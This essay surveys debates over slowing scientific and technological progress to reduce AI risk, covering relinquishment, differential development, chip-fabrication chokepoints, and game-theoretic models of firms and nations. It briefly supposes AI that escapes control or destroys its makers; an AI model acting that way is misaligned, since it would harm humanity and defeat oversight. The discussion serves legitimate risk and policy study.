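# Whether broad slowdowns of scientific and technological progress are feasible or effective

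## General slowdowns and targeted restrictions

A general slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of a whole field of science, or of technology as a whole. A targeted restriction limits one input, product, buyer or activity and leaves the rest of the field free. Both have advocates among people who fear that some technology now in development, most often advanced artificial intelligence (AI), could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. Much of their worry is that researchers may reach a dangerous capability before anyone knows how to control it. Slowing the research would seem to give people more time to learn how. People have disputed since at least 2000 whether anyone could slow it and whether the extra time would be worth having.

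### From the whole economy to a single training run

Most proposals fall between the two extremes, and it helps to order them from the most general to the most targeted.

| Level | What the measure holds back | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| The whole economy | Growth, and with it spending on new technology | Very little |
| All research | Money or permission for science of every kind | Production with existing technology |
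| One field | Computing, neuroscience or chip fabrication | Other fields, so far as they do not depend on it |
| One chokepoint | A machine or material that very few firms supply | Work that does not need it |
| One product or buyer | A listed chip, or sales to a listed country | The same trade with everyone else |
| One training run | The computation that produces a single large AI model | Smaller models, and other uses of the same computers |

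A restriction's breadth is independent of its severity. A government could lightly tax all research, or it could ban the sale of a single machine. A narrow rule can also have broad effects if it applies at a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that restricting them affects everyone downstream. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a de facto monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. In 2018, the United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China. That restriction is targeted because it applies to one country. If it covered every buyer, it would slow computing worldwide and be hard to describe as anything but a general slowdown.

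### Relinquishment and differential development

The modern argument began with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a 2000 essay for *Wired* magazine, he proposed "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" to hold back technologies that are too dangerous, an approach he called relinquishment. He was concerned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) because each might produce things that copy themselves.

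Relinquishment is harder to place on the scale from general slowdown to targeted restriction than the word suggests. Joy's main precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons, was narrow. But he also granted that his three fields do not divide cleanly into military and commercial work, so policing the dangerous part would mean inspecting a great deal of ordinary industry. His critics took him to be attacking whole fields, or knowledge as such. *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) asked whether computer science research should stop, answered "Absolutely not", and called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, placed Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats hostile to knowledge.

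Two years after Joy's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more selective approach in *Existential Risks*. He doubted that a ban could ever completely stop the development of a commercially valuable technology, but he thought people could affect how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers have the means of attack.

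A general slowdown cannot favor protective technologies over dangerous ones, because it delays vaccines as well as weapons. Differential development can still involve broad restrictions, since it implies that a whole field should be slowed if that field is dangerous on balance.

It is difficult to sort protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen points out that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, often while each insists that the answer is obvious. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, or they might give companies and governments a new way to influence them. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side.

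Bostrom, who proposed the principle of differential development, has changed his own classifications. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. By 2014, in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*, he considered faster computer hardware probably bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development. He keeps the idea but wants people from diverse backgrounds to re-evaluate regularly what falls under it. Such re-evaluation seems the minimum needed, given that Bostrom changed his mind about the principle's most important case.

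The same chapter of *Superintelligence* assumes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will eventually be developed. *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a stronger version that covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow. If either version is true, a slowdown can change when a capability arrives, who gets it and what else exists by then, but it cannot prevent the capability permanently.

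The conjecture does not apply if the effort stops altogether, but Bostrom opposes that outcome because he counts permanent "technological arrest" as an existential disaster. *The future of humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defines such a disaster as one that either causes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.

The word "eventually" also makes the conjecture compatible with very long delays. Suitcases with wheels became common only in the late twentieth century, though people had used wheels and luggage for millennia. Paper lanterns rose on hot air many centuries before the first manned balloon flight in 1783. Simple and useful inventions can thus take a very long time even when nobody is holding them back. This makes the conjecture hard to test, because a technology's absence by any particular date would not refute it.

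### Can it be done, does it delay the danger, and does delay help?

A measure is feasible if someone can impose it and maintain it. How strict it has to be depends on the danger. Bostrom says that an imperfectly enforced rule may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of imperfect rules and compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having although they will not stop a determined burglar. Bostrom's doubts about bans applied most strongly to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Advanced chips, by contrast, are made in fabs, which are among the largest and most expensive factories anyone builds.

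Even if a government managed to hold down economic growth, it might not delay dangerous AI capabilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that AI may be only loosely tied to the wider economy. Research and development is a small part of world output, and a slump that led to war or a cold war could speed up military AI while everything else stagnated. The essay adds that if the people pursuing fast breakthroughs kept their pace while the rest of society paused to reflect, the result could be worse than no pause.

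Even if a slowdown does delay a capability, whether the delay lowers the risk depends on the kind of risk. *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, and later writers have kept the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* notes that if nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, of which the arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest case, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. State risks are therefore a reason to hurry out of the condition that causes them. There is no general reason to hurry or to wait with step risks, because the better choice depends on whether people would be better prepared later.

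Delay can lower the step risk of the transition to advanced AI, but it prolongs exposure to the state risks that advanced AI would end. Let *h* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe from those state risks, *s*₀ the step risk if the transition happens now, and *s*ₜ the step risk if it happens after a delay of *t* years. The chance of coming through safely is 1 − *s*₀ without the delay and (1 − *h*)ᵗ × (1 − *s*ₜ) with it, so delay improves the odds when the second number is larger.

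Suppose, for illustration, that the step risk is 10 per cent and the delay is ten years. If *h* is 0.1 per cent a year, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the step risk below about 9.1 per cent. If *h* is 1 per cent a year, the step risk would have to fall below half a per cent, which is a very large reduction to expect from ten years of preparation. This calculation assumes that AI would remove the other dangers. If it would not, those dangers continue with or without the delay, so waiting adds less risk.

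Whether a slowdown reduces risk depends heavily on how dangerous the present condition is. Bostrom thinks the state risks of life before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, reports a doubt from one reader, Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a bare star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been, so it is a poor candidate for the hard step. If that step still lies ahead, it more likely comes from some other danger, perhaps before AI arrives, and waiting is riskier than Bostrom supposes. The argument works only if the hard step is in the future,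 though, and it may equally well have been the origin of life.

### Why computing, chip fabrication and neuroscience

Proposals for slowing a whole field tend to name these three because AI depends on progress in each of them. The case for slowing chips is the simplest. Hardware and software can substitute for each other, so a worse algorithm can reach the same result with more computing power. *Superintelligence 27* illustrates this with hypothetical curves of hardware and software combinations that would play Go equally well. Cheaper and faster chips therefore make AI cheaper whatever method its developers use, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Someone who slowed chip fabrication would not have to decide which lines of AI research were dangerous, but would also slow progress in hospital scanners, telephones and weather forecasts, which use the same chips. Computing as a field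 also includes software, where researchers find better algorithms.

Neuroscience is on the list because it might provide another route to machine intelligence. Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in great detail and using the scan to build software that does what the brain does. Engineers building neuromorphic AI would use some of the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain. People who set out to build emulations may end up with neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom regards as probably a bad outcome.

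Slowing neuroscience would much less clearly help than slowing chips. Brain emulations might be safer than other AI, since they might inherit human values and people know more about how human minds perform. But preserving those values might require a more exact copy than useful work does, humans are often not very nice, and nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. There would probably also be a later transition from emulations to ordinary AI, with its own dangers. According to the guide, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the initial transition, but that the balance is unclear once the later one is included. The Center on Long-Term Risk is similarly unsure whether drawing more people into computer science and neuroscience does good or harm, but guesses that the effect is positive for pure sciences such as mathematics and palaeontology. The case for slowing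 neuroscience is also more dated than the case for slowing chips, because the AI systems that now cause concern learn from data on very large stocks of chips, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

### Four positions

Some hold that any general slowdown would fail because firms and states stand to gain too much commercially from continued progress. Others believe that societies can and should slow progress broadly. A third group would restrict only certain inputs, especially the computing power used to train AI, and leave the rest of science alone. Opponents of both approaches argue that slowing progress raises risk, or that its drawbacks outweigh any gain in safety.

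## The view that commercial incentives defeat a general slowdown

The argument from commercial incentives combines the claim that nobody could impose and sustain a general slowdown with the claim that such a slowdown would change little even if somebody did. Most of the premises people offer mainly support one claim or the other.

### The premises

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2012, compares the semiconductor industry to a bow tie. Many skills, materials and tools feed into a few chip factories, which form the knot, and their chips are used in every field of work. If regulators restricted these factories, Branwen expects that cheap, low-power devices and buyers in poor countries would suffer, and adds that many business arrangements assume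 chips will keep improving. Nearly every industry would therefore have a reason to oppose the restrictions.

Companies also profit from faster chips within a few years but bear only a tiny part of the risk. If a chip helps somebody build a dangerous AI, the harm falls on everyone at some unknown date. Voters are in a similar position, because they know what benefits they would give up in a slowdown but disagree about the catastrophe they would be avoiding. Together with the wide use of chips, these incentives support the claim that nobody could impose a slowdown, since almost everybody would soon lose something and few would notice the benefit.

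A slowdown would become harder to maintain as more firms joined it. If chipmakers cut production, for example, customers would still want new chips, and any firm still making them could charge more. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum exchange, discusses graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. The first contributor asks whether cutting production by 95 per cent for a few years would delay AI. Another replies that this amounts to asking Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, to stop functioning as a business. Any company that abandoned the slowdown would benefit massively, and it might well be the one least interested in safety.

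If one country slows its chip industry, engineers and investors can also move to a country that has not joined the slowdown. This is the main support for the claim that a slowdown would change little, since the dangerous capability would arrive elsewhere at about the same time. It also makes a slowdown harder to impose, because legislators who expect the work to leave see a sure loss and no gain in safety.

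### Who holds the view

Many people who fear advanced AI have accepted this argument. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complains that people in her part of the AI safety community had long dismissed actively slowing AI. She quotes Steven Byrnes, a researcher in that community, who expected regulation of research towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) to fail. He argued that politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies.

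By the middle of the 2010s, most writers who had considered relinquishing AGI rejected the idea. People had never given up a general technology with many beneficial uses. Western countries had abandoned the pesticide DDT and the gases that damage the ozone layer, but those had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields but still supported bans on particular dangerous aspects of a technology, provided that general work on it could continue.

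Anthony Berglas, whom *Slowing Moore's Law* cites as an early advocate of slowing hardware, was an exception. He thought it hopeless to stop the spread of software, since a small team of clever programmers anywhere might take the last step to AI. Making chips requires large investments and teams with many specialities, so he proposed banning the production of faster ones, on the model of controls on nuclear fuel. He also worried that existing computers might already be powerful enough for AI. In that case, he thought, people would ideally make new processors less powerful and destroy the old ones. He argued that machines about as powerful as a 1990 desktop could still run almost every useful application. Berglas no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. The published note of his reversal gives no reasons, so it is hard to know how much weight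 the reversal deserves.

Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on differential progress, is less fatalistic. He grants that economic competition and power politics drive much of the future, and that lobbyists, donors and popularity ratings constrain even political leaders. But he thinks people have some room to influence the result, because ideas in society also shape what donors and voters want.

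Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a recent version of the argument in a January 2026 essay. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he estimates that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI. He calls this a trap, because so much money makes it "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all". This is a claim about feasibility, though Amodei does not call restraint impossible. He wrote the essay as a warning, which he thought worth attempting even though it might be futile.

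Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, goes much further in *The future of AI is already written*. Its founders argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, and say that bans "will only delay the inevitable". This concedes a good deal, since delay is what most advocates of a slowdown want. To show that bans are pointless, the founders would have to argue that the delay must be short or that nobody could use it well.

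In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago rejected this determinism and argued that differential technological development is achievable. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the founders ignore the possibility that people will get better at acting together. He granted that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks it is moving towards more deliberate choice. His argument answers the claim that coordination is impossible in principle, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a slowdown this decade.

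### Five chip makers

A small game with invented numbers shows how private gain and the reward for continuing while others stop work together. Five firms make chips, and each decides whether to stop or continue developing the next generation. The firms that continue will split a profit of 60 equally, while a firm that stops earns 4 from older chips. If even one firm continues, the dangerous capability arrives, and each of the five expects to lose 10. People outside the industry expect to lose far more, but the firms don't bear those losses.

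| Other firms that continue | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from stopping | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 − 10 = 20 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 26 |
| 0 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 4 | 46 |

If all five firms stop, each ends up with 4, and if all five continue, each ends up with 2. The firms would therefore prefer a joint halt even if they cared nothing for the rest of the world. But each firm does better by continuing, whatever the others do, and its gain from continuing rises from 8 when all the others continue to 46 when they all stop.

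Suppose a government fines every firm that continues. A fine of 9 drives out one firm, since continuing was worth only 8 to it, but the other four stay because continuing is now worth 11 to each. A fine of 30 drives out four firms. The last firm then has the market to itself, so it can pay the fine out of its gain of 46, and it still brings about the danger. Only a fine above 46 makes stopping the better choice whatever the others do. If the government catches only half the firms that break the rule, the fine has to exceed 92.

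A subsidy for stopping must exceed the same threshold, so each firm would need more than 46. The government would pay more than 230 in total, nearly four times the profit at stake. A large enough fine costs the government little beyond enforcement, because every firm stops and none has to pay it.

The result is worse if one of the five firms is in a country that has not joined. The four firms under the law stop, but the fifth continues and earns 50. The danger still arrives, and each of the four ends up with −6 instead of the 2 it would have had without the law. The countries that joined could respond by refusing to buy the fifth firm's chips. But stopping would become the firm's better choice only if it lost more than 46 of its 60 in profit, which means closing over three-quarters of its market.

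### Are the incentives as strong as they look?

Grace objects that these arguments treat incentives as unlimited. She suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to assume that any incentive, however small, must be overwhelming, so that no finite cost to industry could outweigh the profits from AI. But profits are finite too, and often motivate people less than one would expect. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939. Chip companies also halt large projects. In January 2014, Intel stopped work on Fab 42, a factory meant to be among the most advanced in the world, after completing about a billion dollars' worth of construction.

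Chips improved reliably for more than sixty years, but *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that nobody in that time seriously tried to slow them. Governments subsidised the research heavily, and the main chip-making countries avoided major wars. Moore's law is therefore poor evidence against Grace, because the trend was never tested against a determined state.

Grace also objects that a technology expected to ruin its maker offers no profit. If a superintelligence would very probably destroy the world, including the people who built it, then nobody has a deep economic incentive to build one. Someone might build one by mistake, but otherwise the designs could go unused, like those for countless other worthless machines. Preventing it might require little more than spreading good information, just as people everywhere avoid eating sand without needing a treaty.

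Grace develops the point with a game between two players. Each player has possessions worth 10 and loses 1 by building. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other, so each should build regardless of what the other does. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. When that chance is 50 per cent, each player should build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back.

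Her payoffs set the boundaries between these cases. Let *p* be the chance of ruin. Against a player who holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only if *p* is below 45 per cent. Against a player who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better only if *p* is below 90 per cent. The game is therefore an arms race below 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent neither player should build. Between 45 and 90 per cent, there are two stable outcomes, one where both players build and one where both hold back.

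One objection to Grace is that firms act on the danger they perceive, which may be much smaller than the real danger. She cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. Under her payoffs, someone with that estimate is in an arms race. But the payoffs are made up, and Grace says that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the research costs. If each player counts extinction as a loss of 100 and everything else stays the same, the lower boundary falls from 45 per cent to about 8, within the survey's range, while the upper boundary stays at 90. Even a fairly low estimate of the risk could then make a joint halt stable, provided each side expected the other to keep to it.

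A company probably would not give ruin so much weight, either. It cannot lose more than it owns, so a catastrophe that killed millions would deter it little more than one that bankrupted it, unless its managers feared for their own lives or had scruples. Grace concedes that the harm may come late enough for decision-makers to accept it in return for a chance at scientific success. A single developer that is optimistic enough can also build a technology that all the others have declined to build.

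If better information raised each firm's expected loss in the five-firm game from 10 to more than 56, a firm that expected the other four to stop would stop too. It would still continue if it expected even one of them to continue, because the loss would then happen anyway and stopping would only forfeit the profit. Convincing the firms of the danger could therefore sustain a joint halt, but they would still need a way to reach one.

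### Does the work move abroad?

In the game, the firm outside the law takes over the whole market at once, but real chip production cannot move that fast. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports a 2012 comparison in which twenty manufacturers could make chips on an old process but only five on the most advanced one. A new fab costs billions of dollars. Branwen argues that regulation would not scatter the industry into many small plants beyond the regulators' reach. The economies of scale are so large that small plants would raise prices and slow processor development, which is what the regulators wanted. The premise that work moves abroad is stronger for AI software, as Berglas saw, because programmers can move without moving a factory.

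A leading country that slows down may also slow its followers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik imagines that the United States slows its technological growth and China does not. He thought it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, but guessed that this mattered very little compared with the pace of technology worldwide. Most civilian progress crosses borders, so slower American research would leave other countries with less to borrow. The United States tended to set the pace in military technology, so slower American work would probably reduce the pressure on others to keep up. Tomasik wrote this between 2013 and 2015, and the argument is less persuasive wherever China now leads or can do without American research.

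Grace doubts that racing is the right response even when a rival refuses to slow down. In one of her models, AI built without adequate safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capability. Half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. A player who devotes everything to safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. Under these assumptions, that is still the best choice, because making the rival's AI partly safe is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace thinks the model probably isn't very good, and its result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival uses.

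She also draws the opposite conclusion from the usual argument about China. If the United States would pass laws against AI risk but holds back for fear that China would press on, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. The premise that work moves to countries outside a slowdown also depends on how many countries stay out, which governments can change by negotiating.

### Targeted restrictions face the same incentives

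If the argument from incentives is sound, it also counts against targeted restrictions, though less heavily. Narrowing a rule weakens the premise about wide use more than it weakens the argument's other premises. A ban on faster chips of every kind would hurt nearly every industry, whereas a limit on the largest collections of AI chips wouldn't affect most people's computers. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends such a limit. Individuals could not legally own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. Nine of them would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would hamper only a few people. According to the page, those people would lose something, but the loss is small compared with the risk of setting the limit too high.

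Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a government could restrict AI chips without also restricting ordinary ones. One argued that enriched uranium requires industrial plant and has no household use, whereas AI chips are only somewhat optimised versions of hardware that billions of people already own and want to keep. Another replied that the optimisation matters, because a government can restrict the optimised chips and leave the ordinary ones alone. That reply seems right as long as the optimised chips are far better for AI. As ordinary chips improve, a government would have to either restrict more of them or prevent less of the dangerous work.

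In the five-firm game, a law that forbids only the dangerous sales needs a much smaller fine than a ban on the whole industry. Suppose one kind of sale, worth 6 of the 60 in profit, causes all the danger, and the law forbids only that kind. A firm that breaks the law alone gains 6 but loses 10 from the danger it causes, so it has no reason to go first. If another firm is already breaking the law, joining it brings in at most 3. A fine above 3 is therefore enough, whereas stopping the whole industry takes a fine above 46. This advantage disappears if the sales that bring in the other 54 are also dangerous.

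The other premises apply to narrow rules as well. The seller still keeps the profit from a forbidden sale, while the risk is shared. Scarcity raises the price a smuggler can charge, and production can move abroad unless the rule covers a chokepoint. Narrowing a rule also changes who fights it. A general slowdown costs many industries a little, so each may leave others to fight it. But a rule on AI chips costs a few very rich companies a great deal, which gives them good reason to lobby, as they have over chip sales to China.

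Mechanize's position leaves even less room for targeted measures. If technologies will arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, nobody can bring protective ones forward or delay dangerous ones, so differential technological development fails along with a general slowdown. Anyone who rejects a general slowdown for this reason cannot consistently recommend narrow restrictions as the realistic alternative.

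## The view that progress can be slowed broadly and should be

Advocates of a broad slowdown must show both that it would make a catastrophe less likely and that somebody could cause it. The best-known arguments each address only one of these points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2013 that slower growth would help, but he had no plan for bringing it about. Branwen explained how governments could slow chip-making but declined to argue that they should.

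### Insights that have to come in order

Yudkowsky grew up believing that economic growth is good, and he still thought this an excellent first approximation for a world of steady progress. He changed his mind because he expected the outcome of AI to depend on whether people learned to build a safe one before somebody built an unsafe one. Safe AI, in his view, needs a theory of how a system can keep improving itself and remain stable. The insights behind such a theory build on one another, so researchers must work them out in order. Developers can more easily cobble together an unsafe AI from many pieces, so many people can work on it at once. Faster growth pays for more people and computers, which he thought would help the unsafe project more. He would have preferred unsafe AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

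Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research takes 30 years however many people work on it, because each insight depends on the one before. Building an unsafe AI takes as much work as today's researchers could do in 50 years, but more researchers can divide that work and finish it sooner. If the workforce grows at a yearly rate *g*, unsafe AI arrives after ln(1 + 50*g*)/*g* years. At 4 per cent growth, that is 27.5 years, before the safety research is complete. Slowing growth to 2 per cent delays unsafe AI to 34.7 years, nearly five years after the safety research is complete.

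Grace granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but replied that growth should have the opposite effect. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy means each person gets more done. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have shared, and will have learned more before a successor has to start without that knowledge. Even robotic cars and better coffee lids save researchers time. In the example, this means holding the number of researchers fixed while each one's output grows. The dates for unsafe AI stay the same, but the safety chain shrinks to 19.7 years at 4 per cent growth and 23.5 years at 2 per cent. Safety now comes first at both growth rates.

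Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what economic growth speeds up. Yudkowsky's argument requires insights to take an amount of calendar time that money cannot shorten. Grace thought it far from obvious that growth would outpace people's ability to think and prepare. She also assumed that a more productive economy would not much change the number of AI researchers. Companies have since hired AI researchers far faster than the economy has grown, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of many people working on AI at once. But this hiring also weakens his conclusion, because it depends on the profits companies expect from AI, which a slightly slower world economy would hardly affect.

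Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky's argument relied on a very long list of claims. He would give none of them more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all of them hold below 1 per cent. Even if they all held, he thought growth would do too little harm by this route for it to be the most important effect of economic progress. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one path to it into many steps and leaving out the other paths. A sceptic could have used this method to "prove" that nobody would land on the moon. That is a good reason to distrust the 1 per cent, but it doesn't answer Christiano's point about the size of the harm. Growth also affects wars, trust between countries and spending on safety, which some formal models of growth and risk examine, and any of these effects could matter more.

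The same discussion clarified that deliberate attempts to slow the world economy would probably have very small effects, and that many would be risky. The question was only what a conscientious person should do when a chance to affect growth comes up. Yudkowsky had some ideas for raising a country's growth and felt inhibited about promoting them, although he thought it very unlikely that anyone would act on them. One critic suspected status quo bias and asked whether people should try to slow growth if it were already 2 per cent higher. Yudkowsky's argument seems to imply that they should, at any rate of growth, if they had a safe way to do it.

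### Time to prepare

Tomasik also leans towards slower growth, but his argument doesn't rely on a chain of insights. He accepts that greater wealth makes societies more reflective, but says the dispute is about how fast they should become wealthy. He asks whether people gain more wisdom per unit of output when growth is slow. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he imagines medieval people developing technology so fast that they reach the verge of general AI. Their institutions would have improved too, but they would have missed centuries of learning. Against waiting, he notes that conditions are fairly good now and might deteriorate, and that people may cooperate less in a stagnant economy because one person's gain is another's loss. He finds the balance unclear.

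More recently, *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". This argument assumes less than Yudkowsky's because it requires preparation to take time but doesn't require the steps to come in any particular order.

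Some years of delay may be worth more than others. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says time is most valuable late in AI development, when the risk of going too fast is highest and researchers have more capable AI to help them. A general slowdown that began now would provide much of its extra time early. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) favor stopping early and being ready to wait for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and they doubt that anyone could safely rely on advanced AI to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, because an AI capable enough to help might already be out of control. They also say nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear.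 They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

### Bostrom's case for slower hardware

If slowing the whole economy is a weak and risky way to gain time, slowing hardware might be a better one. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists Bostrom's reasons for thinking that faster hardware would make AI harder to control. It would bring general AI sooner, leaving less time for reflection and cooperation. It may also favour methods that use brute computation, and the resulting systems seem harder to understand and align. It may create a hardware overhang, which would make later progress more abrupt. It would also reduce the resources needed to build general AI, so more groups, including extreme ones, could join a race. Bostrom recognises that some computer technologies, such as the Internet, may spread wisdom, but he is unsure how large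 a contribution further hardware improvements would make.

Tomasik questions the point about brute force, because brain emulation is a brute-force method too and emulations might be easier to control. AI has nevertheless developed much as Bostrom feared. Scher and colleagues describe training that sets up to trillions of numerical weights in a system whose inner workings nobody can properly explain. Slower chips might not have made AI more transparent, though, because developers might have built smaller systems of the same opaque kind.

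Bostrom's point about resources also affects whether a slowdown is feasible. While dangerous AI remains expensive, governments have only a few developers to watch, and a joint halt needs few members. Each improvement in hardware makes such a halt harder to arrange. This gives advocates of slowing hardware a reason to start before they are certain of the danger.

### A few very expensive plants

Branwen warned that any delay in economic growth kills people, because poverty does, and said he could not make the case for accepting those deaths. He was mainly interested in brain emulation, which needs enormous computing power. He expected slower hardware progress to reduce the chance that emulation would come before other kinds of AI, which might depend more on better algorithms.

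The argument in *Slowing Moore's Law* begins with the small number of chip manufacturers. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, while firms such as AMD and ARM designed chips and left the manufacturing to others. Few companies can afford a fabrication plant, which cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion by 2010. For TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for many other firms, the "1nm" generation planned for 2028 will cost over $32 billion, about as much as the entire Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. The price has therefore doubled about every seven years since 1998. That is slower than the doubling every three or four years that some in the industry once expected, but fast enough to drive many firms out.

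The economies of scale that keep the chip industry concentrated come partly from experience. Manufacturers learn by producing, so the firms that have made the most chips can usually make the next ones better or more cheaply. Researchers have found this pattern in about sixty areas of production. Low wages do little to help a newcomer catch up, because labour is a small share of costs. In figures from the mid-2000s, it accounted for about 16 per cent in older American fabs and less than 10 per cent in newer ones.

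A cutting-edge fab would also be very hard to hide. It can draw some 60 megawatts of electricity and contain 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water. Branwen contrasts fabs with illegal drugs, which people make in small laboratories by fairly simple methods, and with counterfeit electronics, which come from legitimate factories. Regulators would know where the advanced fabs were. They could withdraw subsidies for research, restrict it, or penalise firms that continued it. Without new research, manufacturers could still make existing production more efficient, but Branwen expects those gains to run out quickly.

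Production of the most advanced chips remained highly concentrated in 2025. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that only a few firms, chiefly TSMC, could make AI chips. These firms depended on ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, each of which weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The article says that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain.

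Existing chip manufacturers are still likely to expand. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that a shortage of skilled people will limit growth over the next decade, but that a significant expansion is plausible. Slowing growth further would require deliberate intervention.

Branwen's measure would have broad effects, but regulators would need to deal with only a handful of manufacturers, rather than billions of users and millions of programmers. The breadth of a slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to enforce, though a broader slowdown would probably meet more opposition.

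### Would the chip-making countries agree?

A critic of Branwen's proposal argued that stopping better chips would be politically difficult, without claiming that it was physically harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries had coordinated poorly on carbon emissions, and each would again be tempted to stay out of an agreement. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen himself calls Chinese agreement a remote possibility, because China's government depended on economic growth and regarded international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it.

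He answered the pessimists that people had once been equally sure that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere. Sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, he counted only eight nuclear powers, and several countries had given up their weapons or programmes. The newcomers' bombs were also crude by American and Russian standards. Continuing Moore's law is harder than building a first bomb, because it means repeatedly improving on the best technology in the world. To do the equivalent with bombs, North Korea would have to keep doubling their power even after they exceeded anything the superpowers had built.

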